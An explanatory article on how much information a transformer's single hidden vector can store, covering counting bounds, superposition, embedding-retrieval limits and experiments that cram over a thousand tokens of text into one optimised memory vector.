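# How much a transformer's hidden vector can store, and why language models copy from their context

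## Hidden vectors, bits and the two ways of using earlier text

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It reads text as a sequence of small units and predicts the next unit from the ones before it. For each unit it has read, it holds a list of a few thousand numbers, and it makes the prediction from the latest unit's list. By simple counting, one list could store more than a thousand words of the earlier text, and researchers have stored texts of about that length in a single list and had a model reproduce them. Yet models in ordinary use keep little of the earlier text in any one list. Instead, they retrieve information from the lists of earlier units, and very often repeat a word or phrase found there.

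### One sentence through a model

A model given the unfinished sentence "Mrs Ortega smiled, and Mrs" first cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 28,000 of them are for languages other than English. If we simplify by counting each word and the comma as one token, the sentence has six tokens.

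The model replaces each token with the matching row of a large table, the embedding matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, each row has 4,096 numbers. At this stage both occurrences of "Mrs" have the same numbers, and nothing in the second one reflects the words before it.

A stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, then revises the numbers. A hidden vector is the list of numbers for one token position at one layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions:

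$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the hidden vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from the current and earlier positions, while the feed-forward network (FFN) uses only the vector at position $i$. Researchers call the running sum at one position the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that splitting this sum back into its terms is of little use, because what each layer adds depends non-linearly on what is already there, and an early change also alters the later additions. Finding out what a finished vector holds therefore takes an experiment.

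Attention is the only place where information passes from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, 32 in this model. A head turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the vector at every position up to the current one into a key and a value. It compares the query with each key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream:

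$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\Big) W_O$$

The query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$ each have $d_h$ numbers (128 here), and the matrix $W_O$ converts the result back to the full 4,096 numbers.

At the second "Mrs", a head could put most of its weight on the position of "Ortega" and so carry the surname into the last vector. This works only if the key at "Ortega" encodes that "Mrs" came just before it, which is information a head in an earlier layer can supply. Heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it are called induction heads.

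After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden vector at the final position by another matrix, which gives one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In greedy decoding, which *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) writes as an argmax over these probabilities, the model always emits the most probable token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure.

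Tokens can't attend to later ones, so adding a token doesn't change any earlier vectors. The model can therefore store the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The prompt supplies the first entries, and, as Raschka explains in *kv cache calculations*, each generated token adds one more.

### Bits, cross-entropy and teacher forcing

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and $\log_2 N$ bits settle a choice among $N$. If all 128,256 tokens of a vocabulary were equally likely, naming one would take $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits. In real text it takes far fewer, because context makes some tokens much likelier than others. A model that gives the true next token a probability $p$ leaves $-\log_2 p$ bits to supply: one bit if it gave "Ortega" a probability of one half, ten bits if it gave it 1 in 1,024. The average over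 a text of $n$ tokens is the cross-entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and lower is better. Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Cross-entropy can also measure how much a vector stores. Researchers score a text with the model twice, first without and then with an extra vector fitted to that text and placed in front of the input. The vector's contribution is the drop in bits, which Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) call the information gain in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They add it up over the whole text, whereas the formula above takes an average, so their figures for larger models run to thousands of bits.

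Most such scores come from teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, even where the model would have written different ones. Free-running greedy decoding is a harder test because a wrong token becomes part of the input for everything after it. Kuratov and colleagues compute accuracy by teacher forcing and require more than 99 per cent, so a text of 1,568 tokens can pass with as many as 15 of them wrong.

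Teacher forcing can also make a memory look better than it is, because the correct earlier tokens are a strong hint. In one copying test from *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026), a decoder has to repeat a text from a compressed version while seeing every correct token before the one it must predict. A model that had stored nothing of the text would still score about 42 per cent through ordinary next-token prediction, but close to zero if it couldn't see those tokens. Kuratov and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the number of tokens the model gets right without the vector from the number it gets right with it.

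### Summary and lookup

A model can use earlier text in two ways. It can summarise the text as it goes, so that the current vector already holds what the prediction needs, or it can look up the relevant part through attention when it makes the prediction. After "Mrs Ortega smiled, and Mrs", a summary might record that this is a story in formal English and that a surname should come next, which would favour surnames in general. To prefer "Ortega" over "Smith", the model needs either a summary that includes the name or a lookup that fetches it.

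The two ways of using earlier text differ in when information is selected. A summary fixes what to keep before it is clear which token the next prediction will depend on, whereas a lookup selects after the query exists. Recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, have only the summary. Transformers combine the two, since the vectors that attention reads are themselves partial summaries of the text around them.

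Attention entered language processing as a way to fix a bottleneck in the summary route. Many neural translation systems of 2014 consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector alone. A fifty-word sentence therefore had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that the fixed-length vector limited the performance of these systems. Their model kept one vector for every source word. For each word of the translation, the decoder computed a new weighted sum of these vectors, with weights that depended on its current state.

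They trained both designs on English and French sentences of up to 50 words and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The fixed-vector system scored 17.82 and the attention system 26.75. An attention system trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.50. The bottleneck may not explain the whole gap, because the attention system also had an encoder that read the sentence in both directions. The effect of sentence length is better evidence that the bottleneck matters. The fixed-vector system got sharply worse as sentences grew, while the attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not, even on sentences of 50 words or more.

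One of their examples shows how the fixed vector can fail. The source sentence says that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The fixed-vector system translated the first half correctly and then produced "en fonction de son état de santé", which means "depending on his state of health". The translation kept the topic of health and a similar kind of phrase, but left out the health care worker and the hospital.

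Transformers dropped the recurrent networks and kept the attention, so their memory of a text grows by one set of vectors per token. Thomas (2025), in *The fixed length bottleneck and the feed forward network*, a note he describes as a learner's musings, points out that a bottleneck of sorts remains. The model still predicts the next token from a single vector at the last position, which has only 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This can be enough for a long input probably largely because the vector has to hold much less than the translation encoder's did. It needs only the information that bears on the next token, and Badger argues that this normally comes from only a handful of earlier tokens. If the following prediction needs different ones, attention can fetch them then.

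### Sizes in one model

Llama-3.1-8B makes a convenient example because its dimensions are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 attention heads for the 8B size. Those heads share 8 sets of keys and values, an economy that keeps the cache small. A configuration file for a compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, agrees and gives the exact vocabulary size, 128,256. Dividing 4,096 by 32 heads gives the 128 numbers per key or value. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token then adds to the cache

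$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB},$$

where the first 2 stands for key plus value. gangmuk (2025), in *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load*, arrives at the same figure for Llama 3 8B.

| Item | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of one token | – | at most 16.97 bits |
| One hidden vector | 4,096 | 65,536 bits (8 KiB) |
| Keys and values of one token | 65,536 | 128 KiB |
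| Keys and values of 1,024 tokens | about 67 million | 128 MiB |

Identifying 1,024 tokens takes at most 17,400 bits, a little over 2 KiB. One hidden vector has room for almost four times that much. The cache for the same text is about 60,000 times larger than the text, so nearly all of that memory is used to make the text easy to search rather than to store the words.

Designers have some freedom in how much a model caches per token. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash adds only 3.125 KiB per token to its cache, excluding a bounded store of recent tokens. That is less than one hidden vector of Llama-3.1-8B takes up.

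### Three meanings of capacity

Much of the disagreement about how much a vector "can hold" comes from using one word for three quantities.

The counting limit is the most a vector could hold, given how many distinguishable values it has. For a vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, Kuratov and colleagues write it as

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B this comes to 65,536 / 16.97, or about 3,860 tokens. This calculation doesn't establish whether any network could write or read such a vector.

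Decodable capacity is the longest text that researchers can get a frozen model to reproduce from a vector optimised for that text. They put a memory vector in front of the model's input and adjust only the vector's numbers until the model outputs the text. Kuratov and colleagues reached 1,568 tokens this way with Llama-3.1-8B. That vector came from optimisation, and there is no reason to expect the model to produce a similar one when it reads the same text normally.

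Retained information is what one can recover about earlier tokens from a vector the model produced in ordinary use. Badger froze several models and trained a second network to rebuild a text from the last layer's hidden vector for its last token. For a Llama model with one billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, the second network got 5.3 per cent of the tokens right. Such a figure is a lower bound on retained information, since a stronger decoder might recover more.

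These results are compatible because the vectors were produced in different ways. Recovering 1,568 tokens from an optimised vector is not evidence that a model stores that many when it reads.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden vectors at the last token, and reports no identical pair in billions of comparisons on six models. This is compatible with Badger's 5.3 per cent, because the theorem only says that the vectors differ, however slightly, while Badger tests whether a decoder can recover the text in practice, with a compute budget of around 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm returns the exact prompt, but it needs the hidden vectors of every position and tests candidate tokens one position at a time. They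 leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

The theorem doesn't contradict the counting limit either, because it treats hidden vectors as lists of exact real numbers. The paper notes that quantisation, the rounding of numbers to a limited set of values, can cause different prompts to produce the same vector. At 16 bits per number, Llama-3.1-8B has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different hidden vectors at any one layer. There are more possible prompts than that once prompts exceed about 3,860 tokens, so some of them must share a vector.

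## Upper limits on what one vector can hold

The counting limit follows from a short argument. With greedy decoding, a frozen model always writes the same text from the same memory vector, so it can write at most as many texts as there are different vectors. A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each has at most $2^{d\times b}$ values, and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^L$ texts of $L$ tokens. Every text can have its own vector only if

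$$|V|^L \le 2^{d\times b},$$

and taking logarithms turns this into the counting limit, $L \le d\times b/\log_2 |V|$.

Kuratov and colleagues calculate the limit for a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B. The vector has 32,768 bits and each token takes up to 16.97 bits, so the limit is about 1,931 tokens. A model of the same width with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens would have a limit of 2,098. It wouldn't necessarily store more text, because a smaller vocabulary usually splits the same text into more tokens.

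The bound applies to arbitrary strings of tokens. No scheme can fit every possible 2,000-token text into such a vector, but some longer texts may fit. For example, a vector that makes the model repeat one word forever stores a text of any length. Ordinary prose falls between arbitrary strings and pure repetition, because the model can predict much of it without information from the vector. If the model needed only 4 bits per token from the vector to reproduce a passage, 32,768 bits would be enough for 8,192 tokens.

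### Counting distinguishable prompts

A network may not respond to all sixteen bits used to store each number. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) replace the bits with two quantities. The radius $r$ is the largest absolute value that any number in a vector reaches. The precision $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference that matters. They assume that space divides into cubes with sides of length $\varepsilon$, and that the model's output is the same everywhere inside a cube.

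A single number between $-r$ and $r$ can take at most $1 + 2r/\varepsilon$ values that are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart. The packing number of a region is the largest number of points it can hold with this spacing. For regions of other shapes, comparing volumes gives an upper bound. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ centered on the points don't overlap, and they all fit inside a slightly enlarged copy of the region. The number of points is therefore at most the volume of the enlarged copy divided by the volume of one ball.

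A vector has $d$ numbers and a prompt of $m$ vectors has $dm$, which gives the paper's first theorem. From prompts of $m$ vectors, greedy decoding can reach at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different outputs. There are $|V|^n$ strings of $n$ tokens, so some of them must be out of reach once

$$n > m\, d\,\frac{\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln|V|}.$$

This threshold is proportional to the number of input vectors, $m$. Beyond it, the model can reach at most a fraction $(1+2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}/|V|^n$ of strings, and each additional token divides this bound by the vocabulary size. Ten tokens past the threshold, Llama-3.2-1B could reach at most one string in about $10^{51}$. The theory therefore predicts a sudden failure at a certain length rather than a slow decline.

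The limit also affects random sampling. If greedy decoding can't produce a text from any prompt, sampling never produces it with a probability above one half. If the probability were higher, each of the text's tokens would be the most probable one at its step, so greedy decoding would produce the text.

For Llama-3.2-1B, Meyer and colleagues measured a radius of 41.06. They set $\varepsilon$ to $2^{-10}$, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the 16-bit format fp16. Each number in the vector then has about 84,000 distinguishable values, or 16.4 bits, which puts the threshold at about 1,974 tokens per vector. The simple count gives a similar figure, 1,931, because its formula is the same except that it uses $b$ in place of $\log_2(1+2r/\varepsilon)$.

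The small excess comes from assuming an even grid. Real 16-bit numbers are close together near zero and further apart as they grow, with steps of 1/32 rather than 1/1,024 near 40. This matters more in models with large radii, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Its radius of 309 gives 19.3 bits per number on an even grid, more than a 16-bit number can hold. For that model, the simple count gives a tighter bound of about 833 tokens, compared with about 1,003 from the even grid.

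### Tightening the bound

The calculation so far assumes that a model's vectors fill the whole ball of radius $r$, and that every possible output has an equally large region of that ball. (The "ball" is a cube here because the norm is the largest absolute value in the vector.) Neither assumption is true of real models, and Meyer and colleagues correct for both.

To find the region that vectors occupy, they fed each model random strings of tokens and recorded the last-layer vector at the final position. Some numbers in these vectors vary over a much narrower range than others. An ellipsoid, which in this norm is a box with a separate width for every number, fits the vectors more tightly than the ball, so its packing number is smaller. They also tried a cone, which hardly changed the result.

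They then dropped the assumption of equal regions and sampled 50 million points in the box to see which next token each point would produce. A single token took up 81 per cent of the box in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 38 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B, while most tokens had regions far smaller than the average. In most of the models, the largest regions belonged to frequent tokens such as punctuation marks and common function words. To produce a string of several tokens, a vector has to lie in the region for that whole string. They estimated the size of this region by multiplying the shares of the string's tokens. Since most shares are tiny, a typical string's region shrinks below the model's precision after fewer tokens than the equal split implies. They set the refined threshold at the length where half of all strings have regions smaller than that precision.

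They then compared these bounds with measurements of how many more tokens the model could reproduce with each added memory vector, using the optimisation procedure of Kuratov and colleagues on passages from books. The table gives the bound divided by this measured slope, so a perfectly tight bound would score 1.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Ball | Ellipsoid | Ellipsoid and unequal regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
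| Pythia-160M | 768 | 9.24 | 7.92 | 6.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 9.79 | 8.15 | 5.99 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 7.77 | 6.12 | 4.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 896 | 14.1 | 10.96 | 7.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 20.4 | 15.30 | 10.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 14.3 | 11.86 | 10.71 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 640 | 11.52 | 11.12 | 8.79 |

With both refinements, the bound is about 4.6 to 10.8 times the measured value. The paper's abstract claims a factor of less than 10 across architectures and model sizes, but two of the seven models exceed that even with both refinements, and four exceed it with the plain ball. Another version of the ellipsoid bound, which lets $\varepsilon$ grow with the size of the numbers as it does in real hardware, gives ratios from 7.7 to 18.8.

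The refined figures in the last column are also less certain than the theorem, and are better read as estimates than as proven upper limits. The box comes from vectors that the model computed for random text, and an optimised memory vector may lie outside it. Multiplying the shares of single tokens treats each step as independent of the last. Meyer and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they expect any error to make the bound higher. Also, half of all possible strings means half of all random strings, whereas the measurements used English books, which consist largely of frequent tokens with large regions.

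The measured capacity also depends on the test. Llama-3.2-1B stored about 138 tokens per vector when it had to reproduce texts exactly by greedy decoding. (The conference slides by Meyer and colleagues list 44.54 for this model and 137.77 for Gemma-3-270M, but the ratios and constants in the paper fit only if these two figures were swapped.) Kuratov and colleagues stored 512 tokens of book text in one vector of the same model, under the easier criterion of 99 per cent accuracy with teacher forcing. The ball bound is less than four times that number.

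### Prompts of any length

The limit above grows with the length of the prompt. By itself, it therefore doesn't rule out any particular text, since a longer prompt might still produce it. Another theorem in the same paper caps the total number of outputs across prompts of all lengths.

The proof treats a prompt as a distribution, a record of which vectors occur and in what proportions. This works because an attention layer without position information gives the same result if the whole prompt occurs twice. Position can enter as an additional number in each vector. The distance between two prompts is then the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move the vectors of one prompt to turn it into the other. If a model can't distinguish prompts that are closer than $\varepsilon$ in this sense, it can reach at most

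$$\left(e+\frac{e\,(2r)^q}{\varepsilon^q}\right)^{(1+2r/\varepsilon)^d}$$

different outputs, where $q$ selects the version of the distance.

This assumption is much stronger than finite precision, and Meyer and colleagues point out that finite precision doesn't imply it. Replacing one token in a prompt of a million barely moves the distribution, but a model that looks up a single name in a long document should respond when that name changes. The assumption becomes more believable for sufficiently long prompts, because attention scores are bounded and the weight a head can put on any one position must eventually shrink towards zero as the prompt grows. The paper also derives a cap from a different assumption, that a model can't distinguish an input from a version with a small enough fraction of its tokens removed or duplicated.

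The cap is too high to matter in practice. For Llama-3.2-1B, the outer exponent alone has more than 10,000 digits, and the length at which most strings become unreachable is similarly large. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a string-copying test, but the cap can't explain the models' failures there, because they occurred within the models' ordinary context windows.

### Bits that the reader can't use

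A 32,768-bit file on a disk can hold 1,927 arbitrary tokens because a program can read 17 bits at a time and look up the corresponding token. A transformer has no such operation, since its attention heads and neurons start from weighted sums of the numbers in a vector. The last binary digit of a number alternates between 0 and 1 as the number grows, so no weighted sum can extract it. Several layers together could in principle compute such a digit, but it would be surprising if training on ordinary text had made them do so.

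Models with vectors of the same size differ greatly in how much they can store in one. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both have 2,048 numbers per vector. When Kuratov and colleagues tested them on books, the best memory vectors added 158 correct tokens for Pythia and 426 for Llama, about 8 and 22 per cent of their counting limits. They suspect the difference comes from the quality of pre-training, meaning the data, the computing budget and improvements in architecture. Their comparison doesn't separate these factors, but it shows that the number of bits doesn't set the limit in practice.

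What matters for a network, then, is how much it can store in a form that its own parts can read.

### Superposition

Many researchers think that networks store information as directions. On this view a feature, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of vectors, and a hidden vector is the sum of the directions of all features that are present, each multiplied by its strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states this as

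$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of the matrix $A$ are the directions and $z(x)$ is a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. To read a feature, a neuron or an attention head takes the dot product of the vector with a direction, which a network can do in one step.

In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be perpendicular to one another. If features needed exactly perpendicular directions, a vector of 4,096 numbers could represent at most 4,096 of them. But the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$, so a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference. When one feature is present, the readings for others move slightly away from zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) named this arrangement superposition and showed that small networks learn it.

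The simplest example in "Toy Models of Superposition" is a network that has to represent five features with two numbers. When features are often present together, the network stores the two most important on perpendicular axes and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four, as two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. If one feature of the pentagon has strength 1, its dot products are 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the large negative errors, and a small threshold would remove the 0.31. With two features present at once the errors can add up, so the scheme works only if features are rare.

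How much text would fit into one vector this way? Suppose every combination of a position and a token, such as "Ortega in second place", has its own random direction, and the vector is the sum of the directions for a text of $k$ tokens. To read a position, one takes the dot product with all $|V|$ candidates and picks the highest. The correct token scores about 1. Each wrong one scores a random amount with a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$, and the highest of $|V|$ such amounts is about $\sqrt{k/d}\,\sqrt{2\ln|V|}$. Errors become common when this reaches 1, which happens at

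$$k \approx \frac{d}{2\ln|V|}.$$

For the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 170 tokens, less than 5 per cent of the counting limit of 3,860. This is a rough model of one storage scheme, and a trained network probably won't follow it exactly. A decoder that subtracted each token it had identified before reading the next could recover more tokens. Still, the calculation shows that a simple decoder can recover far fewer tokens than the vector has enough bits to store.

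*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) quantifies the difference between simple and general readers. With either, the number of features that a vector can represent is exponential in its dimension, but a simple reader can handle fewer of them at the same time. With $k$ features present, an unrestricted decoder needs a dimension roughly proportional to $k$, a classical result from compressed sensing. A linear reader needs one nearly proportional to $k^2$, because a guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the interference from all $k$ features pushes a reading the same way. Nearly perpendicular directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the total error can reach $k/\sqrt{d}$, and keeping it small requires $d$ to grow like $k^2$. According to the paper, adding a bias and a non-linear activation to the reader doesn't help much.

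### Which sets of documents one vector can retrieve

Search engines offer a test of dot-product readers outside language modelling. An embedding model turns each document and each query into a single vector, and the engine returns the $k$ documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions the vectors need for every possible set of $k$ documents to be the answer to some query.

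Their theorem uses the same packing idea as the bound on outputs. All vectors have length 1, and every document in the right set must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. Take two different sets, with a document that belongs only to the first and another that belongs only to the second. The query for one set must prefer the first document by $2\gamma$, while the query for the other must prefer the second by just as much. That is possible only if the two queries are at least $2\gamma$ apart. So there must be room for as many well-separated queries as there are sets:

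$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad d \ge \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of a hundred and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. For sets of a thousand out of a billion documents, it is 6,177, more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research use. Attention often needs only one earlier position, and picking out a single item takes far fewer dimensions. The bound for one item in a million is 6, and even random vectors of 128 numbers, the size of a key in Llama-3.1-8B, would separate a million items by the same margin.

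The theorem depends on the margin. Without it, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents, as Weller and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. One construction gives each document its own number $t$ and the vector $(t, t^2, \dots, t^{2k})$. For any $k$ documents with numbers $t_1,\dots,t_k$, the polynomial $-(t-t_1)^2\cdots(t-t_k)^2$ is zero at those documents and negative at all others. Its coefficients, apart from the constant term, form a query that ranks exactly these documents first. With a million documents, however, the gaps between scores can become far too small for 16-bit numbers. More precision can replace dimensions here, just as $d$ and $b$ are interchangeable in the counting limit.

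Weller and colleagues also optimised query and document vectors directly, without an embedding model, so that each pair of documents would be retrieved by its own query. This worked for up to about 36 documents with 10 dimensions and about 626 with 45. They fitted a cubic curve and extrapolated it to 250 million documents at 4,096 dimensions, which they consider too few documents for web search. The extrapolation covers almost a hundredfold increase in dimension, and theory gives reasons to doubt it. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) finds that the best possible embeddings need a dimension that grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The experiment's results therefore probably reflect the limits of this kind of optimisation more than the capacity of the space.

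LIMIT is a dataset for testing real retrieval models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what one person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two correct answers. These answers cover nearly every possible pair from the same 46 people. The best single-vector model, Promptriever, returned only 18.9 per cent of the correct documents in its first 100 results. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, returned 93.6 per cent, and a model that keeps a vector for every token returned 54.8 per cent.

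Results on a small version of the dataset, with just the 46 relevant documents, make it doubtful that the models fail because their vectors have too few dimensions. Free vectors of 12 numbers solved this version completely, but Promptriever, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, returned only 54.3 per cent of the correct documents in its first two results. Training an embedding model on similar examples barely helped with the full dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in its context, answered every query correctly.

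Later work supports this reading. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent analyses that attribute the failures on LIMIT mainly to causes other than geometry. It reports that on realistic benchmarks, too, models often do much worse than their document vectors would allow. The paper also proves that learning a useful single-vector retriever can be infeasible for statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. Suitable vectors can therefore exist even when training cannot find the network that produces them.

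*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of tasks for which a single vector needs a dimension that grows exponentially with the task's size parameter, even if the scores need no margin. Because $2k$ dimensions always suffice when each query has $k$ relevant documents, these tasks must include queries with very many correct answers. The alternative in the title is to keep several vectors per document, much as a transformer keeps separate keys and values for every token in its context.

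## Fitting a text into one vector by optimisation

One way to find out how much text a vector can store is to search for the vector directly, without using a network to produce it. Kuratov and colleagues got the figure of 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B this way, using a procedure that later papers call cramming.

### The procedure

The memory vector starts as random numbers and has the length of one token's embedding. The loss, which the search tries to minimise, is the text's total cross-entropy under teacher forcing,

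$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid m, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $m$ is the memory vector and $t_1,\dots,t_N$ is the text. Backpropagation works out how a small change in each of the vector's numbers would change the loss, and an optimiser moves the numbers a little in the direction that lowers it. The search runs for up to 5,000 steps and stops early if the model predicts every token correctly. On one data-centre processor, it took a dozen or so seconds for short texts in small models and 10 to 20 minutes for long texts in large ones. Every text needs its own search.

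After optimisation, the model can write the text from the vector alone. A transformer can attend to the memory vector at every step, through the keys and values that each layer computes from it. It therefore only needs to find the next token at each step, given what it has already written, and doesn't have to unpack the whole text at once.

Kuratov and colleagues tried 50 texts at each of 16 lengths between 64 and 3,072 tokens to find a model's decoding capacity by the 99 per cent test. The next length tested after 1,568 was 2,048, so a capacity of 1,568 means the true limit lies between the two.

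They also report the token gain, counted in correct tokens, and the information gain, measured in cross-entropy. Both leave out what the model could have predicted anyway.

### Books, new fan fiction and random words

The main test texts came from PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. The table gives results for eight of the fourteen models Kuratov and colleagues tested. Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention and carries a fixed-size memory from token to token.

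| Model | Numbers per vector | Decoding capacity, books | Decoding capacity, random words | Token gain, books | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 71 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 72 | 81 | 431 | 630 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 158 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 141 | 150 | 740 | 1,026 |
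| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 349 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 426 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 720 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 1,094 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

A model might have memorised some of these books, since PG-19 is part of Pythia's training data, and the vector would then only have to identify the passage. Kuratov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 21 long fan-fiction stories published after October 2024, too late to be in the models' training data. The results were nearly the same, so memorisation can't explain the capacity. Llama-3.1-8B again reached 1,568 tokens, with an information gain of 4,769 instead of 4,866.

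The words in the random texts were drawn from a list of 100,000 common ones. The model's knowledge of grammar and of the world barely helps here, yet Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 792 tokens. This figure may slightly overstate what the vector alone can store, because many of these words take up several tokens and the first part of a word makes the rest easier to guess.

Mamba-1.4B matched Llama-3.2-1B on text from books: both reproduced 512 tokens from one memory vector. Mamba can't access the vector again after reading it, so everything it needs to produce those tokens must pass immediately into its fixed-size state. A model can therefore recover this much text from a vector without repeatedly attending to it.

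Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 memory vectors, or 448 per vector. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, nearly filling its 2,048-token context. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1-8B could store *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, in 128 vectors, but this extrapolates to a text about 17 times longer than any they tried.

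### Why the limit follows cross-entropy

When Kuratov and colleagues compared each text's total cross-entropy before and after adding the vector, they found a simple pattern. If a text was too long to fit, the vector lowered its cross-entropy by roughly the same amount, whatever its length. If the text's cross-entropy was below that amount to begin with, the model reproduced it fully. As a formula,

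$$H_{\text{with}} \approx \max(0,\; H_{\text{without}} - C),$$

where $C$ is a constant for each model. A vector thus has a budget of $C$ bits. If the model needs $h$ bits per token to specify a certain kind of text, the longest text that fits has about $C/h$ tokens.

This accounts for the difference between books and random words. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar budget for both, 4,866 for books and 4,541 for random words. Dividing each budget by the corresponding decoding capacity gives about 3.1 per token for books and 5.7 for random words, so a random text uses up the budget almost twice as fast.

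Predictable tokens use almost none of the vector's capacity. Suppose the next word is "Ortega". If the model already ranks it as the most likely word, the vector doesn't need to change the prediction at that point. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the vector has to raise that probability above every other word's without spoiling the predictions elsewhere in the text.

The budget is nearly constant for the three Llama models in the table, but only roughly so for some of the others. In the Llama models, the gains for books and random words differ by 7 per cent or less. The gain on random words is 40 per cent higher than on books for Pythia-1.4B, and 50 per cent higher for OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta. For Mamba-1.4B, the two gains differ by 29 per cent.

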